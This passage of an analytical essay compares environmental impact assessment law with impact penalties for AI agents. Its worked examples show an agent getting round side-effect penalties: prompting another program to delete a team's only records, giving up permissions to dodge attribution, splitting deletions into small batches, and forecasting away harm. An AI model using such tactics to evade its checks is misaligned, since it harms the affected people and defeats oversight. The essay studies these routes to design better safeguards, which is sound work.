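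The Keystone XL example is a counterfactual, and the ruling leaves agencies free to study more than the minimum. But there is evidence that the boundary of federal jurisdiction can be moved. When a gas pipeline inside one state connects to a foreign pipeline at the border, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may leave most of it to the state. The D.C. Circuit (2025) observed that FERC almost always does so, generally keeping only about the last 1,000 feet. American Legal Blogger (2025) suggests that companies can reduce federal review by submitting only part of a project to FERC when the rest may fall outside its jurisdiction. If the parties can move the boundary, it is a poor measure of how much harm a project does.

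### US practice since the ruling

The Council on Environmental Quality has also removed the regulations that required the wider analysis, provisionally in February 2025 and finally on 8 January 2026, according to the timeline kept by Harvard EELP, an environmental and energy law program. In its September 2025 guidance, the Council tells agencies that they need not consider effects they cannot prevent because the actions causing them are outside the agencies' authority or would be started by a third party.

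FERC went further on 18 June 2026, in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Its chair, Laura Swett, announced that the Commission would stop doing cumulative effects analyses because the law does not require them. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) quotes her as saying that the analyses "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money." The order itself objected to treating cumulative effects as a separate category, which it said "exceeds what NEPA requires" (quoted in Harvard EELP, *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis*, 2026). (NEPA is the National Environmental Policy Act.) Commissioner Chang wrote separately that FERC still has a legal duty to assess a project in the context of other existing or planned activities (Sierra Club, *FERC Will No Longer Complete Cumulative Impact Analyses in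 Environment Reviews*, 2026). If the Commission's staff follow Chang's view, they could still do much of the same analysis without a separate cumulative effects section.

Courts have mostly sided with agencies. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the Supreme Court had overridden the circuit's own 2017 precedent, which had required FERC to estimate emissions from burning the gas that a pipeline delivers. The law firm WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of rulings and found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of them. Some judges inferred where an agency had drawn the line on which effects to study, then deferred to it. Agencies did lose some cases in which they had ignored obviously adjacent projects or skipped cumulative effects, but those decisions generally concerned approvals under the old rules. WilmerHale expects such challenges to get harder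 as the new procedures take hold, but the D.C. Circuit (2026) was still dealing with a dispute over a gas terminal's cumulative effects in August.

### Oil that will certainly be burned

A year before the railway case, the UK Supreme Court decided a similar question the other way. Surrey County Council had given a company permission to expand oil production at Horse Hill, in the south of England. The environmental statement covered greenhouse gases released at the well site but left out those from burning the oil, roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the life of the project. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission. In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the court ruled for her by three votes to two.

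Both sides accepted that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned, and Lord Leggatt's majority judgment rests on that fact. On those facts, the majority held that the emissions were effects of the project, even though a refinery came in between, other people would burn the fuel, and the council had no control over them. Leggatt distinguished oil from a material such as steel, which has so many possible uses that nobody could meaningfully estimate the resulting emissions. *Finch* therefore also limits which later effects count, based on what an analyst can predict. Lord Sales, in dissent, thought that emissions from burning fuel were a matter for national policy and that local planners were badly placed to judge them.

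Two European courts have since taken a similar view in disputes over Norwegian oil and gas fields. In May 2025, the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, held that emissions from burning a field's oil and gas are effects of the project. In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights, but said that an assessment should at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad.

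The American and European courts were interpreting different laws, so the split is not evidence that one test predicts harm better than the other.

### People inside the agent's model

A Markov decision process doesn't represent other people separately, so their responses to the agent are part of how the environment changes. If the model leaves out these responses, it also leaves out the burglary, and the penalty is too low.

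The grid-world experiments reveal little about effects that pass through other people's decisions, since nobody in the Sushi world or in the worlds built by Tong and colleagues decides to do harm because of something the agent did.

In a real deployment, a model could miss such responses if designers trained it on records from before they introduced the agent. Those records contain no examples of people reacting to the agent, so the model may predict that everyone will carry on as before. The designers would then have unintentionally adopted something close to an authority rule.

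### Direct and mediated effects

Causal diagrams make it possible to choose. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences. One arrow runs from the open door to the damage in the house, because wind can come in. Another runs from the door to the burglar's decision, and a third runs from that decision to the damage. The burglar's decision is a mediator, and an effect that runs through it is a mediated effect.

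Let Y(a, m) be the damage if the agent does a and the burglar does m, let M(a) be what the burglar would do after a, and let a₀ be the comparison action, here closing the door. Then

total effect = E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a₀, M(a₀))]

direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀, M(a₀))]

where E means the expected value. The direct effect comes from an impossible-sounding world in which the door is open but the burglar behaves as if it were closed.

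Suppose wind does 2 units of damage through an open door, a burglary does 100, and the chance of a burglary is 1 percent with the door closed and 5 percent with it open. The expected damage is 1 with the door closed and 2 + 5 = 7 with it open, so the total effect of the open door is 6. The direct effect is the 2 units of wind damage, which the open door would add even if the chance of a burglary stayed at 1 percent. The other 4 units pass through the burglar's decision, so a penalty that leaves out that path counts only a third of the expected harm.

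In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to train agents that can earn more reward by manipulating something delicate, such as a person's beliefs. Their method deliberately leaves out any effect on reward that passes through the delicate thing and trains the agent to maximize only the rest.

Suppose a program recommends posts and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Angry posts get 10 clicks now and make the reader angrier, which brings 5 more clicks later. Ordinary posts get 12 clicks and don't change the reader's views. An agent that maximizes total reward picks the angry posts, because they earn 15 instead of 12. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the reader's views had developed as they would have by default. The angry posts are then worth only 10, so the agent picks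 the ordinary ones and no longer has a reason to change anyone's views.

Removing the path through a student's beliefs from a tutoring program's objective would leave the program with almost nothing to optimize, because it does nearly all its good by changing what the student believes. An agent can also change people's views by accident. The method removes the agent's incentive to manipulate a reader, but gives it no incentive to avoid posts that happen to make the reader miserable.

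Whether a path is safe to leave out depends on which part of the score it is in. Cutting the path through other people out of the task reward removes a reason for the agent to manipulate them, but cutting it out of the impact penalty removes a reason to avoid harming anyone through them. The Seven County rule resembles a cut to the penalty, because it removes every path that runs through a separate project the agency does not regulate. This comparison is an inference, since Farquhar, Carey and Everitt do not discuss environmental law, but it suggests that designers should usually cut such paths from the reward and keep them in the penalty.

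Penalizing effects that pass through other people's decisions brings back some of the danger that the agent will try to control those people. Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has left the door open can lower its penalty by preventing the theft, whether it closes the door or frightens strangers off the street. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, neither action lowers its penalty. The stepwise baseline therefore seems the better choice when the most likely way to reduce a harm is to control people.

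### Handing the harm to another program

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The quickest way is to delete an old archive that holds another team's only copy of its records. The agent could instead compress other files, which saves a little less. It could also tell the other team's cleanup program that the archive is unused, and the program would then delete it nine times in ten.

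Suppose the saving from deletion is worth 10 and the saving from compression is worth 8. Losing the records is a deviation of 1, and the penalty strength β is 20. These numbers are invented, and none of the legal or technical sources discusses such a case.

| What the agent does | Expected score, authority rule | Expected score, foreseeability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the archive itself | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
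| Messages the cleanup program | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 18 = −9 |
| Compresses other files | 8 | 8 |

Under the authority rule, the agent sends the message. It doesn't control the other team's program, which decides for itself what to delete, so the agent receives no penalty for the lost records. The records are as likely to disappear as if a human employee had sent the same message. Under the foreseeability rule, the agent compresses the files instead.

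The basic penalty formula works like a foreseeability rule if the model contains the cleanup program, because an inaction rollout stops only the agent and leaves the program running. To get the authority rule, designers would have to add it or build a model in which other programs never respond to the agent.

The Supreme Court's reasons for an authority rule do not apply well to this case. The majority expected other agencies to review the wells. Here, the cleanup program would need an impact penalty of its own, and most cleanup programs are simple scripts without one. Even if the program had one, its designers might have attributed the harm to whoever gave it false information. Each side could then treat the deletion as the other's responsibility, which is the gap that Kranz and Perls fear between agencies.

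The agent could also change what it has authority over. If it starts with permission to delete the archive, it can give up that permission and then send the message. This would be segmentation by jurisdiction, as when FERC keeps the last 1,000 feet of a pipeline and leaves the rest to the state. Designers could respond by counting every program the agent starts or instructs as part of the agent. That would cover the cleanup program, but the agent could still persuade a person to delete the archive, or leave a misleading label on it for somebody to find.

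The D.C. Circuit's version of authority would avoid this problem, because the agent can always prevent the deletion by not sending the message, just as the Board could prevent the drilling by refusing the railway. But an agent that has the option of doing nothing can prevent every consequence of its own acts, so the test would exclude nothing and foreseeability would again be the only limit.

Sotomayor's version could still exclude some effects. An agent that runs a company's mail server may have a duty to deliver every lawful message, as a railroad has a duty to carry every customer's goods. If designers penalized it for what people do after reading their mail, it could reduce the penalty only by failing at its job. It makes sense to exempt duties like that, as long as people write down the exemptions in advance and the agent cannot add its own.

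### The price of counting everyone

A foreseeability rule can stop an agent from doing useful things. Suppose an agent could improve a free software library with 10,000 users, and the improvement is worth 10. Each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful with the library, which would add a deviation of 1. The expected deviation is 1, so at β = 20 the penalty is 20. That is more than the improvement is worth, so the agent leaves the library alone. It would also avoid providing a textbook, a road map or a faster internet connection, since with enough users somebody will do harm with almost anything.

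Most of that penalty comes from a bad comparison, because the harmful users already have the old library and nearly all of them would do the same thing with it. If the improvement raises each user's chance of doing harm by 5 percent, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000, the expected deviation from the baseline is 0.05. The penalty is then 1, and the agent goes ahead. A foreseeability rule should therefore penalize the increase in the chance of harm, which the formula for the total effect also measures.

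This correction depends on knowing what people would have done otherwise. The State Department tried to find this out for Keystone XL by asking whether the pipeline would lead to more oil production or whether the same oil would simply travel by rail. The answer can decide the case, and the developer has an interest in it. In September 2024 the High Court in London overturned permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in northwest England. It found legal errors in the government's reasoning that the mine's coal would replace coal from elsewhere and so would not add to global emissions.

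An agent, like the developer, has an interest in predicting that the harm would have happened anyway. A forecast that the cleanup program would have deleted the archive next week reduces the penalty for the message almost to nothing. Such forecasts also hide harm when each of many actors can say the others would have caused it. Designers who use a foreseeability rule should therefore not let the agent forecast other people's behavior. They could use a separate model and check its predictions against what people actually did.

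For an agent that can send messages and start other programs, a foreseeability rule with this kind of forecast seems clearly better than an authority rule. The foreseeability rule's mistakes will often make the agent refuse tasks, and its users will notice and complain. Under an authority rule, the storage costs fall on schedule, and nobody notices a problem until the other team looks for its records.

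## Adding up small effects from one agent and from many

Even a penalty that counts harm caused through other people usually applies to one act at a time. That is enough when an agent destroys an archive in a single deletion, but it may miss damage that builds up from acts each too small to worry anyone, as when many modest withdrawals lower a water table. Environmental assessors have tried to add up effects like these since the 1970s.

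### How effects build up

According to the Council on Environmental Quality, human effects accumulate when a second disturbance reaches a place before the place has fully recovered from the first. Suppose each group of hikers tramples one square meter of moss, and a fifth of all the damaged moss heals before the next group arrives. The damaged area climbs toward 5 square meters. If only a hundredth heals between groups, it climbs toward 100. In general, if each act adds damage e and a fraction r of the total heals between acts, the damage approaches e/r. A single group does the same harm in both cases, so measuring the harm from one visit would not show which total to expect.

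The Council's 1997 handbook lists eight ways for effects to accumulate. Two, indirect effects and effects that cross boundaries, concern where harm ends up, while the other six are more about how it grows. The table's examples for AI agents are inferences and do not come from the handbook.

| How effects accumulate | Handbook's example | A possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition faster than recovery | Loggers cut a forest faster than it regrows | An agent writes temporary files faster than a cleanup program removes them |
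| Time lag | Exposure to a carcinogen | An agent skips a security update, and an intruder uses the gap months later |
| Crowding in space | Many scattered sources pollute one stream | Many agents send requests to one server |
| Fragmentation | Development breaks up a historic district | Agents scatter a customer's records across dozens of folders |
| Interaction | Pesticides do more harm together than separately | Two changes to a database's settings are safe alone but expose it together |
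| Threshold | Climate change alters how the whole system behaves | A disk fills up and every program that uses it stops |

These mechanisms often combine. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, cite a study of a river polluted by nutrients and metals, which concluded that mild, gradual stresses can do more damage than occasional severe ones. They also cite research on three South Korean cities, in two of which the cumulative effect of heat on deaths was still high thirty days after the hot weather.

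### When a sum gives the right total

Suppose a river contains 9 milligrams of oxygen per liter and its trout need at least 6. Two factories discharge into it. The table uses invented numbers and adds a row for two dams that each kill 10 percent of the fish passing through.

| What the analyst measures | First source alone | Second source alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen lost, no interaction | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
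| Trout killed by that loss | None | None | None | All |
| Oxygen lost, with an algal bloom | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Migrating fish killed by two dams | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19% |

In the top row, adding the two factories' separate effects gives the right answer. The trout die because the oxygen falls to 5, although neither factory alone would have killed any. So an analyst can total the pressure correctly and still get the harm wrong by adding up the harm each factory would do alone. It is safer to total the pressure first and then work out what that total does to the trout.

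In the algal bloom row, even the pressures do not add up. The Council on Environmental Quality gives the example of a river that receives both nutrients and heated water. Together they cause an algal bloom, which removes more oxygen than the two discharges would remove separately. For two sources A and B,

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + I

where E is the effect and I is the interaction. I is 2 for the bloom. For the dams it is −1 percentage point, because the second dam cannot kill fish that the first has already killed.

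Nobody has a reliable general rule for predicting I. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* (2022) notes that meta-analyses of laboratory experiments have found few patterns in when effects simply add. An analyst, or someone building a simulator for an agent, therefore has to study the particular combination of effects.

### How often assessors add anything up

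McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, read 89 short US assessments that agencies had announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 (39 percent) mentioned cumulative effects. Of those, eight said there were none but gave no evidence, five called them insignificant without analysis, and nineteen covered some resources but not others. The other three had none of these faults. Short assessments matter a great deal because agencies were writing about a hundred of them for every full statement.

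Full statements get more work, but reviewers found problems in them too. Cooper and Canter (1997), in *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, examined 33 US statements and concluded that practice had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent and inadequate. They recommended, among other things, that agencies give a reason whenever they dismiss a cumulative effect as insignificant. Cooper and Sheate (2002), a different Cooper, reviewed 50 UK statements. Just under half used the term "cumulative effects" or "cumulative impacts," and fewer than one in five discussed the subject.

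In the most detailed recent review, *Same Space, Different Standards*, which covers marine mammals, Hague and colleagues (2022) scored 93 UK assessments from 2009 to 2019 on thirteen criteria and rated 75 percent of them weak or very weak. In 49 percent, the assessors did not consider the project's effects together with those of other activities, which is the main purpose of a cumulative assessment. Sixteen percent discussed whether effects might interact, but none formally assessed it. Assessments for large offshore wind farms did best, with an average of 24 pages on cumulative effects, while those for fish farms averaged a sixth of a page.

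Some of that gap is reasonable, because regulators ask for less detail from smaller projects. Scores also rose over the decade for wind, wave, tidal and cable projects. But the review also found that possible sources of disturbance came up 426 times in the 93 assessments, and assessors dropped half of them before any further analysis, sometimes because the effect was insignificant in isolation. Better writing would not fix this problem, because effects excluded for being small individually cannot be counted in the cumulative total.

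These reviews used different standards, so they cannot show whether practice has improved since 1992, but each found that assessors often don't add up effects even when the law requires it. Blakley and Russell reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018. The most common complaint they found was that people use the term "cumulative effects" without saying what it means, which makes it hard for practitioners to know what to add.

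### Acts too small to review

Governments cannot assess every small project, so they set minimum sizes, and many projects fall below them. In the UK, for example, an intensive fish farm may need an assessment if it is meant to produce more than 10 tonnes of fish a year. Two nine-tonne farms in the same inlet would both fall below that threshold, though together they would produce far more waste than one eleven-tonne farm.

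A developer can avoid assessment by dividing one project into several that each fall below the minimum size, which is called project splitting. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had set size thresholds for projects such as peat extraction without ensuring that developers could not avoid assessment this way. It can still be hard to tell where one project ends and another begins. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, says in its review *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)* that the law could be clearer on how to determine a project's extent.

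Small acts can escape review without anyone intending it. Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues report in *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries* that most assessments in Ghana are of small projects, and that none of those assessments covers cumulative effects. Small projects can also have larger effects for their size than big ones. Blakley and Russell cite a finding that small hydropower plants affected more river and more kinds of habitat per megawatt than large plants.

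The best measurement of how much damage can escape assessment comes from Australia. Under its main federal environmental law, anyone whose project is likely to have a significant impact on a listed threatened species must refer it to the federal government. The person proposing the project first judges whether it is likely to have such an impact. In *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (2019), Ward and colleagues compared maps of forest and woodland clearing between 2000 and 2017 with maps of where threatened species could live. More than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat had been cleared, an area larger than Tasmania. About 93 percent of that clearing was never referred to the federal government for assessment.

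The study does not show that landowners deliberately split their clearing into small pieces. Some of the clearing may have qualified for exemptions for older land uses, and the animal may not have been found in all of the potential habitat. But even if the real figure were much lower, federal officials would have been examining only a small part of the loss, and a careful assessment of the other 7 percent could not have made up for what they didn't examine.

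### A charge for each act or a running total

AI designers also have a reason to exempt small changes, since almost everything an agent does changes something. Suppose they ignore any deviation below 0.01 in a single step. The other team's archive from the storage example holds 1,000 records. As before, deleting it is worth 10 to the agent, losing it counts as a deviation of 1, and β is 20. The agent can delete the records all at once or in 125 batches of eight, each a deviation of 0.008.

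| Rule | Score if deleted at once | Score if deleted in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each step, nothing exempt | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Charge for each step, changes under 0.01 exempt | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Running total, first 0.01 exempt | 10 − 19.8 = −9.8 | 10 − 19.8 = −9.8 |

If the exemption applies to each step, the agent deletes the whole archive in small batches without penalty. Ordinary trial and error would lead it to do this, because small batches score higher, even if it has no notion of evading a rule. Designers who want to ignore trivial changes should therefore exempt a small amount of the total rather than of each step.

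Without any exemption, charging for each act works better than one might expect. Let D(n) be the deviation after n acts. If the agent pays for the change that each act makes, its payments over N acts are

[D(1) − D(0)] + [D(2) − D(1)] + … + [D(N) − D(N − 1)] = D(N) − D(0)

All the middle terms cancel, so the agent's total penalty equals the damage it has done. This holds even if there is a threshold, though the act that crosses it then receives most of the penalty.

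The trouble is what happens before that act. Suppose an agent runs 24 jobs a day and each leaves behind a gigabyte of temporary files. A cleanup program removes 20 gigabytes a day, and the disk has 400 gigabytes free. The files grow by 4 gigabytes a day, so the disk fills after 100 days and every program that uses it stops. (These numbers are invented too.)

Under the stepwise baseline, the inaction rollout for a job on day 50 has the agent stop and the cleanup program gradually clear the disk. The rollout without that job is almost the same, so the agent receives almost no penalty for any job until the one that would fill the disk. If its model is perfect, it refuses that job, but by then it has already used up the space that everyone else needed. If it models the free space as 500 gigabytes, it fills the disk without having been penalized for the failure.

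Simulating the agent's usual behavior instead of inaction does not solve this. The agent runs today's job in one simulation and skips it in the other, then carries on as usual in both. The disk fills at nearly the same time in each, so the difference is again close to zero. The comparison changes only one act, so it cannot detect harm that comes from repeating the act.

Designers could detect this buildup by keeping a running total. They would compare the disk with what it would contain if the agent had never started, as under the initial inaction baseline. On day 50 the difference is 200 gigabytes, even though no single job added more than one. They could then set a cumulative limit, which caps the total change from all actions together. If the limit were 200 gigabytes, the agent could run 24 jobs a day until day 50 and about 20 a day after that, because it could then add files only as fast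 as the cleanup program removed them. Similarly, a forester who limits the total loss of trees can cut no faster than the forest regrows once the limit is reached.

The designers do not need to know exactly where the threshold is, as long as they set the limit far enough below it. This helps because the Council on Environmental Quality calls finding thresholds "often problematic" and suggests comparing the total with regional or national goals when the threshold is unknown. Designers who would rather penalize each increase than set a limit could treat the threshold as uncertain. If the disk is equally likely to fail at any point between 300 and 500 gigabytes, each gigabyte beyond 300 adds half a percentage point of risk, and the designers can penalize the agent for that risk as it adds each gigabyte.

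Running totals also have faults. If one total covers everything, an agent can offset the loss of an archive by tidying up a disk, so each valued component needs a separate total. An agent that has reached its limit may be unable to do something urgent, and it may reach that limit on trivial jobs in the first week, because the limit doesn't restrict its effects before then. If the total returns to zero at each restart, earlier damage becomes part of the new baseline and is no longer counted.

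Penalizing every act and also limiting the total effect seems better than doing either alone. A penalty on every act, however small its effect, lets the agent take that effect into account while it can still choose another act. A limit on the total restricts repeated acts that look harmless individually. The total also has to be counted for each thing at risk, across all agents, rather than separately for each agent. If each agent may delete 1% of an archive without penalty, an agent that can start a hundred helpers can delete all of it.

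### Thousands of permits and one treaty

Limits are harder to set when many people are acting. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia and joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protects their right to hunt, fish and trap, but also lets the government take up land for uses such as mining and logging. Over several decades, provincial officials approved wells, pipelines, roads and logging there, mostly one application at a time. By the time the First Nations' case reached trial, 85 percent of their claim area lay within 250 meters of an industrial disturbance.

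In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the provincial Supreme Court ruled that the province had broken the treaty. The province had argued that it would infringe the Nation's rights only if no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap remained. Justice Emily Burke rejected that test and asked instead whether development had significantly diminished those rights. The court found that it had, and that the province had no adequate process for assessing or limiting cumulative effects on treaty rights. The court did not have to find that any particular well or road had broken the treaty.

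The court barred the province from authorizing further activities that would add to the breach, but suspended that order for six months to let the two sides negotiate. The province did not appeal. In January 2023, it agreed to an annual limit of 750 hectares on new disturbance from oil and gas development in the claim area, and to a fund to restore damaged land.

*Yahey* is unusually strong evidence because a court heard the province's defense at a long trial and still found that the approvals together had broken a legal duty. The case is also unusual because the Nation had a treaty that protected a way of life across a whole territory, so there was a legal standard for the approvals' combined effects. In most places, an official can approve the next well without breaking any rule about the wells' combined effects.

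### Limits for a whole region

Researchers have argued for years that somebody should assess a region before companies propose individual projects in it. A company that wants to drill one well has little reason to study every other well, and no power to limit them. A regional planner can ask how much disturbance the region's caribou can tolerate, set a limit, and then consider whose projects to allow within it. Blakley and Russell cite an argument that a project consistent with a good regional plan should not need a separate cumulative assessment.

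Some governments already assess cumulative effects. Olagunju and colleagues report that Queensland, Australia, designates "cumulative management areas" where coal seam gas extraction affects groundwater, and regularly predicts and reports the combined impact. Industry funds most of this work. *Cumulative effects assessment under the World Heritage and Ramsar regimes* reports that a two-year assessment of government policies led to the Great Barrier Reef's first policy on managing cumulative impacts. These cases show that governments can organize such work, but not that it has improved the condition of the groundwater or the reef.

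Canadian law has required companies to assess cumulative effects since 1995, but Blakley, Noble and MacLean note in *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment* that the results have drawn more criticism than praise. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 allows regional assessments but leaves them to the environment minister's discretion. Olagunju and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify when a regional assessment is necessary or how later project decisions should use it.

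Even a regional assessment may give little attention to cumulative effects. According to *Regional Assessments Under the Canadian Impact Assessment Act*, the terms of reference for an assessment of exploratory drilling off Newfoundland and Labrador mentioned them only briefly. The assessment did model drilling from 2020 to 2028 and map it against other activities, but it did not find a high level of clustering, so the brief treatment may have been reasonable in that case.

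Missing data is another obstacle. Researchers who studied changes in Canada's Athabasca River found that nobody had collected the measurements they needed for the whole watershed. In other cases the data exist but belong to competitors. Developers in the UK may be unwilling to share confidential plans, and wind power researchers have said that getting enough information from rival companies is difficult or even impossible.

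Regional planners and project assessors can also leave cumulative effects to each other, so that no one takes responsibility for them. In New Zealand, regional plans usually mention cumulative effects but imply that decisions on individual projects will deal with them. At the project level, Olagunju and colleagues found that practice was weak overall and that assessments of small projects often omitted them completely. A limit prevents this only if one body tracks the total and has the power to refuse whatever would exceed the limit.

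### Harm that no single agent causes

In 2001 New Zealand's Court of Appeal also treated other people's effects as background when it defined cumulative effects as those of the proposed activity, excluding the effects of other activities. Later decisions have cast doubt on how widely that definition applies. In 2017 the Environment Court refused permission for a new gravel quarry near Christchurch, mainly because of the combined impact it and the existing quarries would have on people living nearby.

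An impact penalty can include the narrow definition even if no one chose it. The usual baseline is what would have happened if this agent had done nothing while everyone else carried on. Suppose ten companies' agents share a server that fails if six or more agents run a heavy job at once, and a failure counts as a deviation of 1.

| Agents running the job | Does the server fail? | Usual deviation for each agent | Usual total | Shapley share for each agent | Shapley total |
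|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 10 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 1 |

When all ten agents run the job, each can correctly predict that the server would fail even if that agent did not run it. Each penalty is accurate on its own, yet no agent is penalized for the failure. When exactly six run the job, any one of them could have prevented the failure by not running it, so all six receive the full penalty. Adding agents beyond six therefore reduces the penalty even though it makes the failure more certain.

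The Shapley value corrects the total. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing the gains from cooperation. Here, it penalizes each agent for the average difference it makes when it starts its job, taken across every order in which the agents could start. The sixth agent to start always causes the failure, and each of the ten is sixth in a tenth of the orders, so each is penalized for a tenth of the failure. Ten agents can start in about 3.6 million orders, so for larger groups designers would normally have to use a sample of the orders or a shortcut.

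Even a correct division of the penalty may not prevent the harm. Let β be 20 and let each job be worth 3. With all ten running, each agent gains 3 and is penalized 2, so none has a reason to stop. Their combined gain after the penalty is 30 − 20 = 10, whereas if only five ran the job, the server would stay up and the combined gain would be 15. The server's owner can get the better result by allowing at most five heavy jobs at a time. As with the gas wells in British Columbia, someone still has to decide who gets the places, but keeping the server up no longer depends on each agent's forecast of what the others will do.

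*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies side effects from robots that do separate jobs in a shared space. A warehouse robot carrying a large shelf may cause no trouble alone, but several in one corridor can block the way for human workers. The method divides a penalty for the joint result among the robots by comparing that result with situations in which a given robot had been doing something else. Each robot then plans with its own share of the penalty. In the paper's tests, this reduced side effects and remained practical as the number of robots grew.

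That setting is cooperative, and the designers know the joint penalty. Agents from rival companies are more like rival wind developers. The companies may not share what their agents are doing, and each would prefer the others to take the blame. A shared limit needs less information than a fair division of blame, because whoever runs the server only has to count the jobs. It does need a safeguard against splitting, where a company divides one heavy job into ten light ones.

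Keeping count is much harder when a society's institutions are at risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI with an "accumulative" one, in which harms such as manipulation, security failures and loss of trust build up and interact. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. In the handbook's terms, the effects interact and then cross a threshold.

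*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces more of that work, small losses of human influence could add up without any sudden shock, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Each replacement might be a sensible choice for the company or agency that makes it.

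Both works are arguments about what could happen, not measurements. Their mechanisms are plausible, and a penalty on one agent's separate acts would probably miss the kind of harm they describe. This harm also poses a problem for shared limits, which need someone able to enforce them. A court could order British Columbia to stop, and a server's owner can refuse the sixth job. But if the damage falls on the institutions that would set and enforce a limit, imposing one becomes harder the longer they wait.

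## Deciding how much change is too much

To judge a predicted effect, environmental assessors have to choose a significance threshold, the level at which an effect becomes serious enough to change the decision. Designers of an impact penalty make a similar choice when they set the penalty strength, β.

### Criteria and yardsticks

Suppose runoff from the bypass will warm the trout stream. An assessor will usually ask how much warmer the water will get (magnitude), how many kilometers of stream will warm (extent), how many summers the warming will last (duration), whether shade trees on the bank could cool the water again (reversibility), and whether the valley has other trout streams (context). The answers matter in combination, because a two-degree rise that might do no lasting harm over a week could kill the valley's last trout if it happened every summer for forty years.

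The assessor then needs a threshold for judging significance. The easiest to defend is a legal standard, such as a maximum water temperature. Horvath said in a conference presentation that Canadian guidance recommends using government standards, but was surprised at how many practitioners fail to explain how they determined significance. A legal threshold can also affect which government may act. In *Triviality and Significance of Federal Environmental Effects*, Olszynski (2024) took up the concern that the Supreme Court of Canada's 2023 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act had set a minimum size of effect for federal jurisdiction.

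An ecological limit, such as the temperature at which trout eggs die, is closer to the actual harm but harder to find. *A Pragmatic Approach for Developing Landbase Cumulative Effects Assessments with Aggregated Impacts* describes setting thresholds as a major scientific challenge, partly because the shape of the response to disturbance is often unknown. If trout numbers collapse above 20 degrees, that temperature is an obvious limit, but if they fall steadily as the water warms, no particular temperature stands out. In *Identifying Thresholds for Ecosystem-Based Management*, Samhouri, Levin and Ainsworth (2010) developed a method for finding the level of human pressure at which a small change in that pressure would greatly improve the ecosystem.

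Where assessors have neither a standard nor a known limit, they rely on professional judgment.

### Sixty-eight statements with few significant impacts

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examines how assessors reach these judgments in practice, using 68 statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland, and New Zealand. Most places had ten statements in the sample, and most of the statements dated from 2012 to 2015. The number of potential impacts varied widely, but assessors everywhere called few of them significant. The overall median was two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts.

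Many statements covered too short a period to include the worst harm. Nine concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, which can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of the nine covered no more than four years after closure. Only one, for a mine in British Columbia, covered as long a period as the published science would suggest. The study areas were harder to judge because many statements did not identify the animal population being assessed. But in every jurisdiction, several statements used boundaries that did not follow the animals' ranges.

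Cumulative effects were unlikely to be found significant. Only 4 percent of the statements covered the possibility that effects might strengthen or weaken each other, and another 15 percent covered the possibility that they might simply add up. None included extra mitigation for cumulative impacts, perhaps because a developer controls only its own site.

In about a fifth of the statements, assessors judged significance both before and after the proposed mitigation. Of the 447 significant impacts in these statements that had some mitigation attached, they decided that 425 would no longer be significant afterward. Yet Singh and colleagues found no statement in the whole sample where assessors had assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. Some of the promised mitigation was also worded vaguely, with phrases such as "where feasible" or "will attempt."

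In every statement, assessors relied on professional judgment for most or all of their decisions about significance, and 69 percent of the statements did not clearly describe the criteria. About half used numerical thresholds for some impacts, often without explaining the choice of numbers. The people affected directly shaped the result only in New Zealand, where teams of Maori participants in five statements identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them.

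The abstract of an earlier draft of the study, *Scientific Shortcomings in Environmental Impact Statements Internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2018), more bluntly attributes this judgment to "developer-paid consultants" and calls for an end to "pro-development conflict of interest." The published abstract contains neither phrase. The study did not compare paid consultants with independent ones, so it cannot show how much the payment matters.

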